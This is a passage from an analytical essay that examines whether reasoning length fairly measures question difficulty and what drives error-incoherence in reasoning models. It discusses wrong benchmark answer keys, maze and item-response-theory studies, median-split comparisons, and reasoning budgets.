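A few wrong answer keys affect error-incoherence most when a model makes few real errors. Suppose a model gives the true answer in 99 per cent of attempts at each of 100 easy questions and 60 per cent of attempts at each of 100 hard ones. Whenever it errs on a given question, it chooses the same wrong option. The table compares its error-incoherence when every key is right with its error-incoherence when three keys in each group are wrong and the model never chooses the option a wrong key names.

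| Score and answer keys | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, all keys right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logarithmic, three keys wrong | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Brier, all keys right | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Brier, three keys wrong | 0.25 | 0.57 |

With correct keys, error-incoherence either stays flat or falls from the easy questions to the hard ones. With three wrong keys in each group, it rises steeply under both scores. In a typical run, the wrong keys account for three of about four recorded errors on the easy questions, but only three of about 42 on the hard ones. If the model also reasons longer on the hard questions, sorting by length will show a clear upward trend caused by the wrong keys.

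The real benchmarks have enough doubtful answer keys for this to matter. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked a subset of MMLU by hand, tracing questions to their original sources where possible, and found a "non-negligible" proportion of errors. *Lie to Me* (2026) puts the error rate in MMLU's keys at about 6.7 per cent, with errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics.

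GPQA's Diamond subset is more carefully checked and includes only questions that two independent experts answered correctly. The experts who rechecked it for *FindTheFlaws* (2025) still disagreed with the question writers on 7 of the 198 questions, or 3.5 per cent. The researchers marked those questions as unreliable, which is a weaker judgement than calling the answer keys wrong.

When many models give the same answer to a question and it differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) examined 94 such questions from a medical benchmark, on each of which at least eight of twelve models had given the same answer. On 59 of them, an AI auditor objected to the key, and a second AI reviewer rejected it despite being instructed to defend it. Clinicians have not yet confirmed these judgements.

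Models can also share a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When gpt-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for one of the Claude models. On one question, all four models answered D but the answer key listed B, which could be a shared mistake or an error in the key.

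*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) warns that unanimous disagreement with an answer key is a reason to review the key but isn't evidence that it is wrong. A hand check of three GPQA Diamond questions found independent evidence that the key was wrong for only one. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed one of its wrong options twice.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method to flag suspicious answer keys in six of 165 GPQA Diamond questions. Weaker models answered these questions almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same option, which the key marks wrong. According to the paper, GPQA's writers designed the wrong options to attract non-experts, so the keys may well be right.

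Convergence of this kind turns variance into bias as models improve, whether the cause is a trap or a wrong answer key. It would make larger models look more coherent, so it can't explain why error-incoherence sometimes rose with model size. It could explain part of the rise with reasoning length, mainly by lowering error-incoherence on questions where models reason briefly and make few real mistakes.

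The flip rate doesn't depend on the answer key, so its rise with reasoning length on GPQA stands even if some keys are wrong. Researchers could test whether variance really makes up a growing share of the errors by removing the questions with doubtful keys and checking whether error-incoherence still rises with length.

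## Whether reasoning length is a fair measure of difficulty

"Hot Mess" sorts questions by reasoning length and treats length as a stand-in for difficulty. Some of its findings support this. Accuracy fell as average length rose, and reasoning lengths were strongly correlated between models, so different models tended to reason longest about the same questions. The larger Qwen3 models also reasoned for about as long as the smaller ones. But length had no strong relation to what the paper calls "human labels of question category".

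Category labels are a weak test of whether reasoning length measures difficulty. If a category is a subject such as organic chemistry, it contains both easy and hard questions, so length could track difficulty closely even if it were unrelated to category.

The agreement between models is more informative, because it means that length isn't just a quirk of each model. But it doesn't show why they agree. A question might produce long traces in every model because it is hard, because it needs many easy steps, or because it has several defensible answers. Models also learn from similar text, so a question that is unfamiliar to one is probably unfamiliar to the others. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the traces.

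### Mazes with a known amount of work

Researchers can measure a maze's difficulty by counting the operations that A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route across a grid, takes to solve it. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and scores each one as the number of steps taken to reach it plus the fewest steps that could remain if there were no walls. It repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest score and adds that cell's neighbours to the list until it reaches the goal.

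*Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) report on a small language model trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each maze came with the shortest route and a written log of the operations the search algorithm A\* used to find it. The model learned to write a similar log before giving a route. If it had truly learned A\*, its logs would be longer for harder mazes. The training mazes were all generated with Wilson's algorithm, which makes mazes without loops. On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, the model found a valid route 80 per cent of the time.

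Valmeekam and colleagues then compared the length of the model's traces with the length of A\*'s logs on five kinds of maze. They did the same for a second model, which they had trained on grids with randomly placed walls. The table gives two correlations for each comparison. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the two lengths follow a straight line when plotted against each other, while the rank (Spearman) correlation only measures how similarly they order the mazes.

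| Training mazes | Test mazes | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | All five kinds | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Wilson | Wilson | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Wilson | Random walls | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Random walls | All five kinds | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The rank correlation matters more than the ordinary one because sorting questions into groups by length uses only their order. On familiar mazes, the rank correlation was almost perfect. The ordinary correlation was much lower, which could come from a few logs that ran far too long. Suppose the correct logs for 1,000 mazes range evenly from 500 to 4,500 tokens, and a model writes a log of the right length for 990 of them but runs on to 32,000 tokens for ten others picked at random. The ordinary correlation would be only about 0.36, but the rank correlation would still be 0.98.

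On the grids with random walls, the Wilson-trained model's trace lengths no longer had any relation to difficulty, and the model failed to find a valid route through any of the grids. Palod and colleagues found something similar on 100 grids with no obstacles. The model solved only five, and some of its traces ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens.

They concluded that length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how much computation it needs. The results fit that explanation, although the researchers compared different kinds of maze rather than measuring distance from the training data on a scale. The empty grids are also a less clear case, because they are trivial for a person but not necessarily for A\*. Every cell in the rectangle between the start and the goal has the same A\* score, so the algorithm may explore many of them before it reaches the goal.

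Unfamiliarity can also make a problem hard. In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model only on mazes whose A\* logs were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. It solved 68 per cent of new mazes in that range, but only 16 per cent of mazes with logs of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. The failures could be due to the extra work those mazes needed or to their being unlike the training mazes. Likewise, the GPQA questions that draw the longest reasoning may be intrinsically hard or merely unusual.

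Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that a trace's length measures the work done on a problem. The researchers paired each training maze with the log of a different maze. A model trained on these mismatched pairs solved 83 per cent of new Wilson mazes, slightly more than the model trained on correct logs. Yet none of the traces that led to its correct routes was a valid search of the maze it was solving.

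These small models learned to imitate a log, whereas developers usually train commercial reasoning models by rewarding right answers. That difference in training could change how length relates to difficulty. Neither maze paper measures how much answers vary, so the two papers can help test whether length tracks difficulty, but not whether harder tasks go with more varied answers.

Multiplication offers a similar test for a full-sized reasoning model, with difficulty measured by the number of digits. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits, however long its reasoning was, and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve. Its right-or-wrong score hardly varied within either range, even though the larger numbers were far harder to multiply.

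### Difficulty estimated from many models' answers

Most benchmarks have no operations to count. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, instead estimates the difficulty of questions from the answers of many test-takers. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each language model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b. The probability that the model gets the question right is

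p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The statistician knows neither number in advance, so software starts with a guess for every θ and every b, then adjusts them together until the formula's predictions fit the recorded answers as well as possible. If every model attempts every question the same number of times, the formula ranks the questions in the same order as a simple count of failures. Unlike the count, the formula also puts questions and models on a shared scale.

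In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) used this method on the answers of 32 models to estimate the difficulty of 500 problems in each of three fields: competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once). The table shows the formula's results for an imaginary programming problem with a difficulty of 1, based on their ability estimates for three of the models.

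| Model | Ability | Predicted success rate | Variance of a right-or-wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.60 | 83% | 0.14 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.64 | 41% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −4.61 | 0.4% | 0.004 |

The problem is equally difficult in all three rows, but the formula predicts about 60 times as much variance for the middle model as for the weakest, because the problem's difficulty is close to the middle model's ability.

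The difficulty estimates were stable when Gjølbye and colleagues left out any one model. The new order of the problems had a rank correlation of at least 0.99 with the old one, so the tested model's own answers had little influence on the difficulty scores. The estimates agreed only moderately with other measures of difficulty. Their rank correlation was 0.55 with the programming problems' ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest site, 0.42 with the levels assigned to the mathematics problems, and 0.56 with the number of logical conditions.

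The method also can't show why a model failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest estimated ability of all 32 models in programming and satisfiability, but in mathematics it ranked below a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters. Answers that the scoring software couldn't read might explain this better than weak mathematical ability. On 43 of the programming problems and 30 of the mathematics problems, every model failed every time, so the data can't show which of those problems are harder.

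Gjølbye and colleagues used the difficulty scores to study what happens inside a model as it reasons. At each token, the model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, which they treated as a point in space that moves as the model writes. They measured how direct the point's path was by dividing the straight-line distance between its start and end by the total distance travelled.

Longer paths tend to be less direct for purely mathematical reasons. A point that takes N equal steps in random directions typically ends about √N steps from its start, so its directness (distance from the start divided by path length) is about 1/√N, or 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. Harder problems produced longer traces, so their paths would look less direct even if the model reasoned about them in the same way.

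Before correcting for length, the median rank correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 for the six reasoning models on programming problems. The researchers then predicted the directness of each model's path on each problem from the logarithm of trace length, subtracted the prediction and correlated the remainder with difficulty. The median rose to +0.41, so harder problems tended to have more direct paths than their length predicted. For comparable models without reasoning training, the corrected median was close to zero (−0.04). The reasoning models' corrected medians were +0.05 in mathematics and +0.26 in satisfiability, where the models without reasoning training had almost the same median (+0.24).

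If length captured everything about difficulty, removing its effect should leave nothing related to difficulty. The programming result suggests that problems with equally long traces can still differ in difficulty, in a way that shows up in the model's internal states. But the results depend on how the researchers remove the effect of length. They tried three other methods. One ranked the models in nearly the same order as the main method, another gave an unrelated ranking (−0.003), and the third gave one closer to the reverse (−0.62). The gap between reasoning models and the others on programming problems appeared with all four methods, though its size varied.

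The change of sign is a reason for caution about any study in which length and difficulty rise together. "Hot Mess" would need the opposite correction, holding difficulty fixed to check whether answers still vary more when reasoning is longer. Difficulty scores from item response theory would make this possible, because two problems with the same difficulty score (b) can have traces of very different lengths. Gjølbye and colleagues had several attempts by each model at each problem, but averaged the path measurements across attempts and did not analyse how much the answers varied.

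### Questions that take people longer

Another outside measure of difficulty is how long people take to answer. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed public data from people and six open reasoning models on three sets of questions. H-ARC has visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule and fills in a grid. INTUIT tests intuitions about physical and social situations, and Cortes has two-choice questions about how things are related. Wang left out a fourth set, on arithmetic, because the models got nearly everything right.

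On H-ARC, models tended to write longer traces for the puzzles that took people longer, but the rank correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, correlations of that size mean that, for two puzzles picked at random, the one with the longer trace also takes people longer about 55 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a separate reasoning trace, the correlation between output length and human time was −0.05.

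Wang also compared right and wrong attempts at the same question to see whether longer attempts were more often right. The table's final column shows how much models differed from people on this measure. A negative number means that, compared with people, the models' right answers came from shorter attempts than their wrong ones.

| Questions | Number of questions | Human attempts | Difference between models and people (log units) |
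|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | 400 | 4,091 | −0.66 |
| INTUIT | 144 | 1,536 | −0.41 |
| Cortes | 86 | 20,052 | −0.97 |

In separate analyses of people and models, people's successful attempts at an H-ARC puzzle took about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones, while models' correct traces were about 21 per cent shorter than their incorrect ones. INTUIT showed the same pattern less clearly. The Cortes figure looks the largest but is the least reliable, because each model made only five to eight errors. When Wang analysed people and models separately on the Cortes questions, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both.

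People and models differed most clearly on hard puzzles. On the hardest H-ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 38 per cent longer than their failed ones, compared with 14 per cent on the easiest quarter. Some people seem to have given up early, since the fastest quarter of failed attempts involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Models tended to reason at length when they were failing, and their traces contained more hedging. A short human attempt can mean either that the puzzle was easy or that the person gave up, which is one reason to expect only a weak correlation between the time people take and the length of models' traces.

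The models also did poorly on these puzzles. The four with the most data failed 80 to 95 per cent of the puzzles for which Wang could score an answer, so their trace lengths come mostly from failed attempts. Trace lengths from more capable models might follow human times more closely.

The data contain only one attempt by each model at each question, and Wang notes that repeated samples were unavailable. So when Wang compares right and wrong traces for the same puzzle, the traces come from different models, and a puzzle that is easy for one may be hard for another. The data also can't show how much a single model's answers vary.

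Hassid and colleagues, who had repeated attempts at each question, also found that shorter attempts were more often right, which is a problem for sorting questions by length. Suppose that on every question in a benchmark, a model's right attempts take 4,000 tokens and its wrong ones take 6,000. Its attempts will then average 4,100 tokens on questions it gets right 95% of the time, 4,800 on those it gets right 60% of the time, and 5,900 on those it gets right 5% of the time. Sorting the questions by average length would rank them exactly by the model's own failure rate, the circular measure of difficulty that the sorting was supposed to avoid.

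The agreement between models offers a partial solution, because researchers can sort one model's questions by another model's reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues did this when they compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, but in their main experiment they grouped questions by each model's own reasoning length.

### When length can stand in for difficulty

Reasoning length is a reasonable way to sort questions into broad groups by difficulty when the questions are of the same kind, resemble the model's training data and are often within its ability. The Wilson mazes met these conditions, and length ranked them almost perfectly by difficulty. On a real benchmark, researchers can't directly check the resemblance to the training data, but they can check whether accuracy falls from the shortest group to the longest, preferably using other models' accuracy. In "Hot Mess", GPQA and MMLU passed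 this check, but SWE-bench did not for o3-mini.

Reasoning length is a misleading measure of difficulty when a study mixes different kinds of task. A model may use many tokens on a long multiplication that is easy for it, and few on a short trick question that it gets wrong every time. Length is also misleading when many attempts reach the token limit, because it then depends on the limit the researchers chose.

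Even where reasoning length separates easier groups of questions from harder ones, comparing only questions with similar trace lengths doesn't control for difficulty. Bao and colleagues found correlations of 0.49 and 0.57 between length and difficulty. Assuming a linear relation, problems with equally long traces would still vary in difficulty 82 to 87 per cent as much as the whole collection does. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question avoids the need for a proxy for difficulty, because the question is identical in both groups.

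## Comparing short and long attempts at the same question

The strongest control in "Hot Mess" uses the natural variation in length between attempts at the same question. For each GPQA question, Hägele and colleagues split a model's attempts into two groups at the median length. For each SWE-bench task, they split the attempts at the median number of actions. They then calculated accuracy and error-incoherence separately for the shorter and longer attempts.

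If a question has 30 attempts, splitting them at their median length puts about 15 in each half. Suppose the median is 3,500 tokens on one question and 12,000 on another. A 5,000-token attempt at the first question counts as long, and a 10,000-token attempt at the second counts as short. Every question appears equally often in both halves, so a difference between the halves can't come from one having harder questions.

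### Results on GPQA and SWE-bench

Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half of attempts on both GPQA and SWE-bench. On GPQA, this was true of Qwen3 as well as the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Accuracy on GPQA and the overall score on SWE-bench differed little between the halves.

The similar accuracy makes the GPQA result easier to interpret. Qwen3 answered with a single letter, so its total error depends only on its accuracy. If both halves have the same accuracy, only a larger variance can raise error-incoherence. The dispute about dividing variance by error, which made it hard to compare models of different sizes, therefore matters much less here. This argument applies less strictly to the models that stated probabilities, because their error also depends on their confidence.

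Wrong answer keys are also less of a problem here than when the researchers sorted questions by length, because a question with a wrong key appears in both halves and adds about the same bias to each.

Using only 15 attempts per half introduces a small error. Researchers estimate a model's average answer from the same attempts whose spread they are measuring, which makes the measured variance too small. With squared errors and 15 independent attempts, it is too low by one fifteenth on average, so a true error-incoherence of 0.60 would come out at about 0.56. Both halves shrink by the same proportion, so this slightly narrows any gap between them but can't create one.

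On SWE-bench, an agent's score on a task depends on whether its code passes all the tests, while error-incoherence depends on each test separately. An attempt that fails one test out of ten gets the same score as an attempt that fails nine, so similar scores don't guarantee similar total errors. The researchers also scored attempts that reached the message limit as unchanged code, and these attempts would normally fall in the longer half. If the other long attempts at a task succeeded, this rule would add variance to the longer half. Repeating the analysis without the attempts that reached the limit would show how much the rule affects the result.

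### Whether longer attempts are less accurate

Other researchers have found larger differences in accuracy between short and long attempts at the same question. Hassid and colleagues took each model's 20 attempts at a question and compared the shortest, the longest and one chosen at random. The table gives the accuracy of each type of attempt on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Shortest attempt | Random attempt | Longest attempt |
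|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 69.1% | 65.1% | 57.6% |
| R1-32B | 64.7% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 64.7% | 63.7% | 54.5% |
| R1-670B | 75.8% | 76.2% | 63.1% |

The longest attempts were clearly worse, but for three of the four models the shortest were within about two points of a random attempt. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore seems to occur among unusually long attempts, and splitting attempts at the median length would make it look smaller by averaging those attempts with more typical ones. If only the longest of 20 attempts were less accurate, by 13 points, the average for the longer half would fall by 1.3 points. The results in "Hot Mess" are therefore compatible with these, even without allowing for the difference in models.

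Hassid and colleagues also divided the questions into thirds by each model's success rate. In the middle third of GPQA Diamond, R1-670B's right attempts averaged 10,900 tokens and its wrong ones 16,000. In the hardest third, both averaged 17,900 tokens, and the other three models' right attempts were slightly longer than their wrong ones. But on the hardest competition mathematics problems, right attempts were shorter for all four models. The results may differ because GPQA is multiple choice, so some right answers to its hardest questions are lucky guesses, which would take about as long as wrong ones.

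These averages combine attempts at different questions within each third, and the easier questions in a third supply more of its right attempts. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, avoided this by comparing responses to the same problem. They took 30 problems from each of five mathematics collections and generated ten responses to each with two small reasoning models. For each problem that had both right and wrong responses, they subtracted the average length of the right responses from that of the wrong ones. On average, wrong responses were 5,541 tokens longer for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,910 tokens longer for the one with 7 billion.

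A small number of very long failures could account for much of that gap. Unlike Hassid and colleagues, Yi and colleagues don't mention excluding responses that ran out of tokens. In one example they print, the smaller model's text breaks down into repetitions of "Wait" under a limit of 16,000 tokens. If half of the wrong responses reached that limit and all other responses, right or wrong, took 5,000 tokens, the gap would be 5,500 tokens.

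*To Think or Not to Think*, from September 2026, reports in more detail how accuracy changes with length. It used three Qwen3 models, two collections of mathematics problems and 64 attempts at each problem. The researchers standardised the length of each attempt by subtracting the average length of the correct attempts at that problem and dividing by the standard deviation of those lengths. For example, if the correct attempts average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, a 5,500-token attempt has a standardised length of +1.5. On a problem whose correct attempts average 10,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,500, a 13,750-token attempt has the same standardised length.

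The researchers then grouped the problems by success rate. On problems that a model solved in more than 25 per cent and up to 75 per cent of attempts, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct attempt, and fell when attempts were much shorter or longer. On easier and harder problems, length made little difference. Three models from other families gave broadly similar results, though the pattern was clearer in some than in others.

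Accuracy on easy problems is flat across lengths partly because the models solved most of these problems in all 64 attempts. The share solved every time was between 72 and 94 per cent, depending on the model and the collection. Accuracy on those problems is 100 per cent at every length the model produced, so it can't change with length. The effect is concentrated on partly solvable problems at least partly because their accuracy has the most room to change.

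If accuracy peaks at middle lengths, the shorter and longer halves of the attempts can be equally accurate even though accuracy varies with length. Suppose accuracy is 50 per cent in the shortest quarter of attempts, 70 per cent in each of the next two quarters, and 50 per cent in the longest. Both halves then average 60 per cent. The similar accuracy of the two halves in "Hot Mess" therefore doesn't rule out a relationship between length and accuracy.

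Thirty attempts at a single question also can't reliably show whether the shorter or longer half is more accurate. During training, the method in *To Think or Not to Think* splits a model's 16 attempts at each problem into a shorter and a longer half and checks which is right more often. When the halves differed, a random 8 of those 16 attempts favored the same half only about three-quarters of the time. A fresh set of attempts would probably agree even less often. Averages over hundreds of questions are much more stable, but they can hide opposite results on individual questions.

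### The solution-space objection

The LessWrong critic who raised the solution-space explanation aimed it specifically at this comparison. If long arguments can justify more of the options than short ones, the gap between the short and long halves could come from the questions. The critic accepted that length and error-incoherence are correlated, and disputed only what this shows about models.

Suppose a chemistry question asks which of four compounds reacts fastest. The right answer is A, but a familiar rule of thumb suggests B. Arguing for C or D takes longer because it requires assumptions about the solvent and possible side reactions. A model chooses A in 40 per cent of its short attempts and 40 per cent of its long ones. Its wrong answers are all B in the short attempts, but are split evenly among B, C and D in the long ones. The table gives the Brier scores for the short and long attempts.

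| Attempts | A (right) | B | C | D | Bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter half | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.4 |
| Longer half | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.6 |

Accuracy and total error are the same in both halves, as was roughly true in the study, but error-incoherence rises by half. With the logarithmic score, it would rise from about 0.67 to almost 1. Either increase can occur without the model losing track of the question.

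The explanation can work even when there are only two possible answers. Suppose the easy argument leads to the right answer on one question and the wrong answer on another. In its short attempts, a model gets the first question right 90 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent of the time. In its long attempts, it also finds the argument for the other answer, and its success rates become 70 and 50 per cent. Average accuracy is 60 per cent for both short and long attempts, but error-incoherence rises from about 0.38 to 0.58.

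This version could apply to SWE-bench, where each test either passes or fails. A bug report may suggest one obvious small fix, while an agent that takes more actions may find several larger changes it could reasonably make. This version also resembles the pattern Hassid and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond, where long attempts tended to be worse on moderately difficult questions but not on the hardest ones.

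However, being able to argue for three answers doesn't explain why a model chooses different ones on different attempts. A model that weighed the arguments the same way every time would always choose the same answer or, if it could state probabilities, always give the same probabilities. Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini could state probabilities, yet their error-incoherence was higher in the longer half.

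The objection therefore needs a further assumption, such as that each attempt finds only some of the available arguments and gives them too much weight. That would be a fact about the model as well as the question. But a careful person with limited time might do the same, and it would still be quite different from a model losing track of its reasoning.

### What could answer the objection

Comparing models on the same questions can test whether the solution space alone causes the gap. If it does, models with similar accuracy should show similar gaps. If one model's error-incoherence rose by 0.20 from the shorter half of attempts to the longer half and another's rose by only 0.02, the questions couldn't be the whole explanation.

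When the researchers sorted questions by length, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly identical slopes, as one would expect if the objection were right. But these models belong to one family, so similar training could have given them the same habits, including a tendency to wander when they reason for a long time. The slopes differed between model families, which suggests that the model matters too. This comparison is imperfect, because the families also differed in how long they usually reasoned.

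A better version would standardise length separately for each model and question, then check whether the questions with large gaps for one model family also have large gaps for another. Strong agreement would suggest that the gaps depend on the questions. It wouldn't show that the number of defensible answers was responsible, because different models may struggle with the same questions.

Researchers could instead count the defensible answers without using the tested model. Experts who hadn't seen its answers could write the best case they could for each option, first in 100 words and then in 1,000. Other experts would judge which arguments were plausible. If the objection is right, short and long attempts should differ only on questions where more options become plausible at 1,000 words. If the gap were just as large on questions where only one option was plausible at both lengths, something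 else would have to be causing it.

This would be expensive for graduate-level science. It would be cheaper to start with problems that have only one defensible answer, such as long multiplication. A gap there would be strong evidence against the objection, although finding none wouldn't prove that the objection explains the GPQA result.

### Different example questions in the prompt

The GPQA comparison holds the question fixed but not the whole prompt, because the model attempted each question three times with each of ten sets of example questions. If some sets lead the model to reason for longer, attempts made with those sets will fall mostly in the longer half.

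In an extreme case, five sets of examples might always produce short reasoning and the answer A. The other five might always produce long reasoning, with the answer depending on the set. Answers in the longer half would then vary much more, even though the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Splitting the attempts by length would therefore compare different prompts as well as different lengths. The SWE-bench comparison doesn't have this problem, because the agents repeated the same task 30 times without changing examples.

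Hägele and colleagues reported how many GPQA questions had at least one changed answer, with separate figures for repeated sampling and for changes of prompt. To detect an effect of the prompt, they checked whether the most common of three answers differed between ten sets of examples, but three attempts per set are too few for this. Suppose a model chooses A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, whatever the prompt. B will be the most common of three answers about 35 per cent of the time. All ten sets will have the same most common answer only about 1 per cent of the time, so nearly every question of this kind would appear to be sensitive to the prompt.

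A nested analysis handles this better because it treats the attempts as belonging to ten groups of three. It measures how much answers vary within a group, where the prompt is identical, and how much the groups' success rates differ from one another. Those rates would differ somewhat by chance even if the prompt had no effect. With three attempts per prompt, the variance expected by chance is one third of the variance within groups, so

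variance due to prompts = variance of the ten success rates − (variance within prompts) / 3

The table applies this to three invented questions. The model gets 15 of 30 attempts right on each, so the questions would look the same in an analysis that left out the prompts.

| Right answers out of 3 with each prompt | Variance within prompts | Variance of the ten success rates | Estimated variance due to prompts |
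|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.133 | 0.179 | 0.135 |
| 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.267 | 0.080 | −0.009 |

On the first question, all the variation comes from the prompts. On the second, prompts and random sampling contribute about equally. On the third, the success rates differ no more than they would by chance, and an analyst would treat the small negative estimate as zero. With so few attempts, estimates for individual questions are unreliable, but their average over a benchmark would be useful.

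The same grouping can improve the comparison of lengths. For each prompt, an analyst could put the shortest of the three attempts in one group and the longest in another, leaving out the middle one. Every question would then have ten short attempts and ten long ones, with one of each from every prompt. Hägele and colleagues have released their data, so this wouldn't require new attempts.

If error-incoherence were still higher among the long attempts, the reason couldn't be that some prompts produce longer reasoning. But some of the variation in answers within each group would still come from the prompts. Measuring the variation from sampling alone would require at least two attempts per prompt in each group, or at least four per prompt in total.

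### When the course of an attempt determines its length

Even when the question and prompt are the same, the length of each attempt isn't set in advance. Suppose a model usually solves a problem by one method in 3,000 tokens. On some attempts, it makes a mistake, reaches a contradiction and uses another 5,000 tokens trying to recover, then gives one of several answers. These attempts will fall in the longer half of the attempts and make the answers there more varied. The mistake caused both the extra length and the unusual answer, so stopping the model earlier wouldn't have made it more consistent.

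This variation needn't change average accuracy much. A slip makes an attempt less likely to be right when the model's usual method works, but it may help when that method leads to a wrong answer. Over many questions, the two effects could roughly cancel out.

The longer half may also be more varied because its attempts differ more in length. On GPQA Diamond, the shortest of R1-670B's 20 attempts averaged about 8,100 tokens, a random attempt about 11,800 and the longest about 18,000, so lengths extend much further above a typical attempt than below it. If attempts of around 12,000 tokens usually gave one answer and those of around 18,000 another, the longer half would look inconsistent even though attempts of similar length agreed. Researchers could check this by sampling 120 attempts at each question and comparing four groups of 30, grouped by length, although the longest group would still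 cover the widest range of lengths.

The median split adds little to what sorting by length showed about the kind of variation that occurred, except about breakdown. Frequent breakdowns would probably have reduced accuracy in the longer half, so the similar accuracy is some evidence against them. A modest number of breakdowns could still account for part of the gap.

To find out whether length itself makes answers vary, researchers would have to control how long the model reasons, for example by changing its reasoning budget, rather than compare attempts that happened to differ in length.

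## Making a model reason for longer

A reasoning budget is a limit or target for how much a model reasons. An experimenter can have the model attempt the same questions under both a low and a high budget. The experimenter sets the budget before the model begins, so the budget can't depend on a question's difficulty or on a mistake the model makes halfway through.

This advantage lasts only if the analyst compares all the low-budget attempts with all the high-budget ones. Regrouping the attempts by the number of tokens the model actually used would let difficulty and mistakes affect the comparison again. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reports this happening in an experiment that assigned models different reasoning lengths and measured their accuracy. The estimated effect changed sign when the analysis used the number of steps the models wrote instead of the assigned length.

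### Reasoning budgets on GPQA

Hägele and colleagues tested different reasoning budgets on GPQA, using OpenAI's low, medium and high settings for o3-mini and o4-mini, and budgets from 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Larger budgets raised accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly lowered error-incoherence. By contrast, when attempts were split at their median length, the longer ones had higher error-incoherence, and this difference was much larger than the one between budgets.

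Both results can be true, because slips can make the longer attempts more varied at any budget. A larger budget also lengthens the attempts without slips, and it may let the model correct the slips it makes. Hägele and colleagues think better backtracking and error correction probably explain the improvement, but the companies don't publish how their budget settings work.

Error-incoherence can fall only slightly even when variance falls more, if bias falls too. Sonnet 4's accuracy improved, so its answers may also have become more consistent. The variance at each budget would show this more directly than the ratio.

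The effect of a budget also depends on the model and the question. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, compared low and high effort on the same 200 questions. At high effort, the model Sol got all six steps right on 74 per cent of questions, up from 59.5 per cent at low effort, while Gemini fell from 15.5 to 8 per cent. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that extra reasoning began to do harm at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. A single budget could therefore help on some questions and hurt on others, which an average score would not show.

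### Controlled and natural overthinking

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, compared assigned and natural differences in reasoning length on the same tasks, most of which they had designed to reveal harm from long reasoning. In what they call controlled overthinking, the prompt gave a token budget and a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink". For OpenAI's models, they set the built-in effort level instead. In natural overthinking, the prompt didn't mention a budget. The model answered each question five times, and the researchers ranked the attempts by length, then calculated the accuracy of all the shortest attempts, all the second-shortest, and so on. This resembles the median split, but with five groups instead of two.

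One task asks the model to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and ignore up to five irrelevant pieces of mathematics. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning got longer, both when it chose how long to reason and when it was given larger reasoning budgets. When DeepSeek-R1 chose how long to reason, its accuracy with five distractions fell from 70 per cent in its shortest attempts to 30 per cent in its longest, but larger budgets did not cause a similar fall. Accuracy on logic puzzles also declined more consistently with the length models chose than with the budget they were given.

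Gema and colleagues suggest that an explicit budget may discourage unfocused exploration. But selection alone could produce DeepSeek-R1's results, because the longest of five attempts is often one in which the model struggled. Assigning a budget doesn't pick out such attempts. Selection can't explain why Opus 4 did worse with larger budgets, so the extra reasoning, or the instruction to do it, was probably the cause.

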